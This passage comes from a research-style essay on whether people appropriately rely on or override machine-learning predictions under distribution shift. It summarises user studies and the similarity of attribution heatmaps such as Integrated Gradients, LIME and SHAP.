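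The interactive version did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions, but participants in the court tasks were more likely to call the help useful. As with the visual puzzles, an explanation can give people a better impression without improving their results. The court participants were also more likely to say that demographic features had influenced them (age in the release task, and race and sex in the reoffending task).

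### Why people may keep relying on the model

The court tasks give some hope that people depart from a model's answers on unfamiliar cases. But in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that under covariate shift people relied on the model more on the shifted cases, where it performed worse, according to Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*.

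The profession task showed a weak result in the same direction. People agreed with the model up to 4 points more on the shorter biographies, but the difference was significant in only one group. Liu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model because the short texts left them unsure of their own answers. If so, the effect of a shift depends on whether it makes people doubt the model or their own judgment.

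People also often get no feedback showing that the model has become worse. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people then judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. If those cases are mostly familiar, people may trust the model more than they should on unfamiliar ones. A published accuracy figure can mislead them in the same way, because results on one dataset are an unreliable guide to performance on shifted data (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*).

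*Warnings and Endorsements* addresses the numerical counterpart of keeping the old override rule after a shift. It hypothesizes that people who correct a model's estimates do so by too similar an amount on familiar and unfamiliar cases. For example, if a model underestimates ordinary house prices by 5% and unusual ones by 30%, someone who always adds 10% corrects the ordinary prices too much and the unusual ones too little.

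Another option is to improve the confidence score. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues) cites earlier work in which people performed better with models that reported low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. An accurate low-confidence warning requires less interpretation than a heatmap, but it may be hardest to get from the models that most need it.

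### Deciding in advance where to trust a model

Lai and colleagues gave people more time to study a model before relying on it. 240 online participants acted as moderators of a discussion forum. They searched for keywords, looked at how a model handled comments containing them, and wrote rules for where to trust it, instead of judging comments one by one. For example, a participant might decide that the model reliably recognises toxic comments that contain a certain insult.

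One model was trained on comments from the same community and the other on different data. The participants' rules made both models more precise, meaning that a larger share of the comments they flagged were toxic. With either model, the combination of model and rules beat the model alone. It also beat keyword rules alone with the first model but not with the second, so the moderators would have done better without the second model, as in the second row of the override table.

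Some participants also saw explanations, which helped them find rules more efficiently. There was weak evidence that explanations also improved their experience. This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations in a study that includes shift, but the benefit was in writing rules, and it doesn't establish that an attribution helps someone recognise a single wrong prediction.

### Would anyone notice a strange attribution?

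The override rule works only if people can see that something is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues, who found that heatmaps can look normal on unfamiliar images, also measured how much those heatmaps differed from the heatmaps of a network trained on such images. They computed attributions for 190 small pictures of clothing with two networks, one trained on clothing and one on handwritten digits. For each picture, they compared the two heatmaps by structural similarity and by the rank correlation of the pixels.

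| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |

For the first two methods, the networks' heatmaps looked fairly similar, but their pixel rankings were almost unrelated. The attributions did reflect the difference between the networks, but a person might not see it. Part of the resemblance may come from the outline of the garment, since the clothing pictures have plain black backgrounds. With guided backpropagation, the rankings were similar too, as expected from a method that barely depends on a network's learned weights.

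Structural similarity is only a stand-in for human judgement, but Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw each photograph with the model's predicted breed and a heatmap, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. In the shifted condition, the dogs belonged to breeds the model had not learned, so its predictions were wrong.

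Participants did not recommend the model in this condition, mainly because they saw that the labels were wrong, and the heatmaps played little part. Judging a dog classifier by its labels is sensible, but someone who can recognise a wrong label doesn't need an attribution to reject it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently in tasks where they have no expertise. An attribution would matter most in those tasks, but people would also have the least basis for judging whether it looked wrong.

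Applying the override example to a real system would require measuring how often its attributions look wrong to users on shifted inputs, separately for correct and wrong predictions. Researchers could then show the same shifted cases to two groups, one given only predictions and the other given predictions and attributions. Liu and colleagues had no group with predictions alone, and Adebayo and colleagues showed heatmaps to everyone. Zhang and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues made this comparison, but not on shifted inputs.
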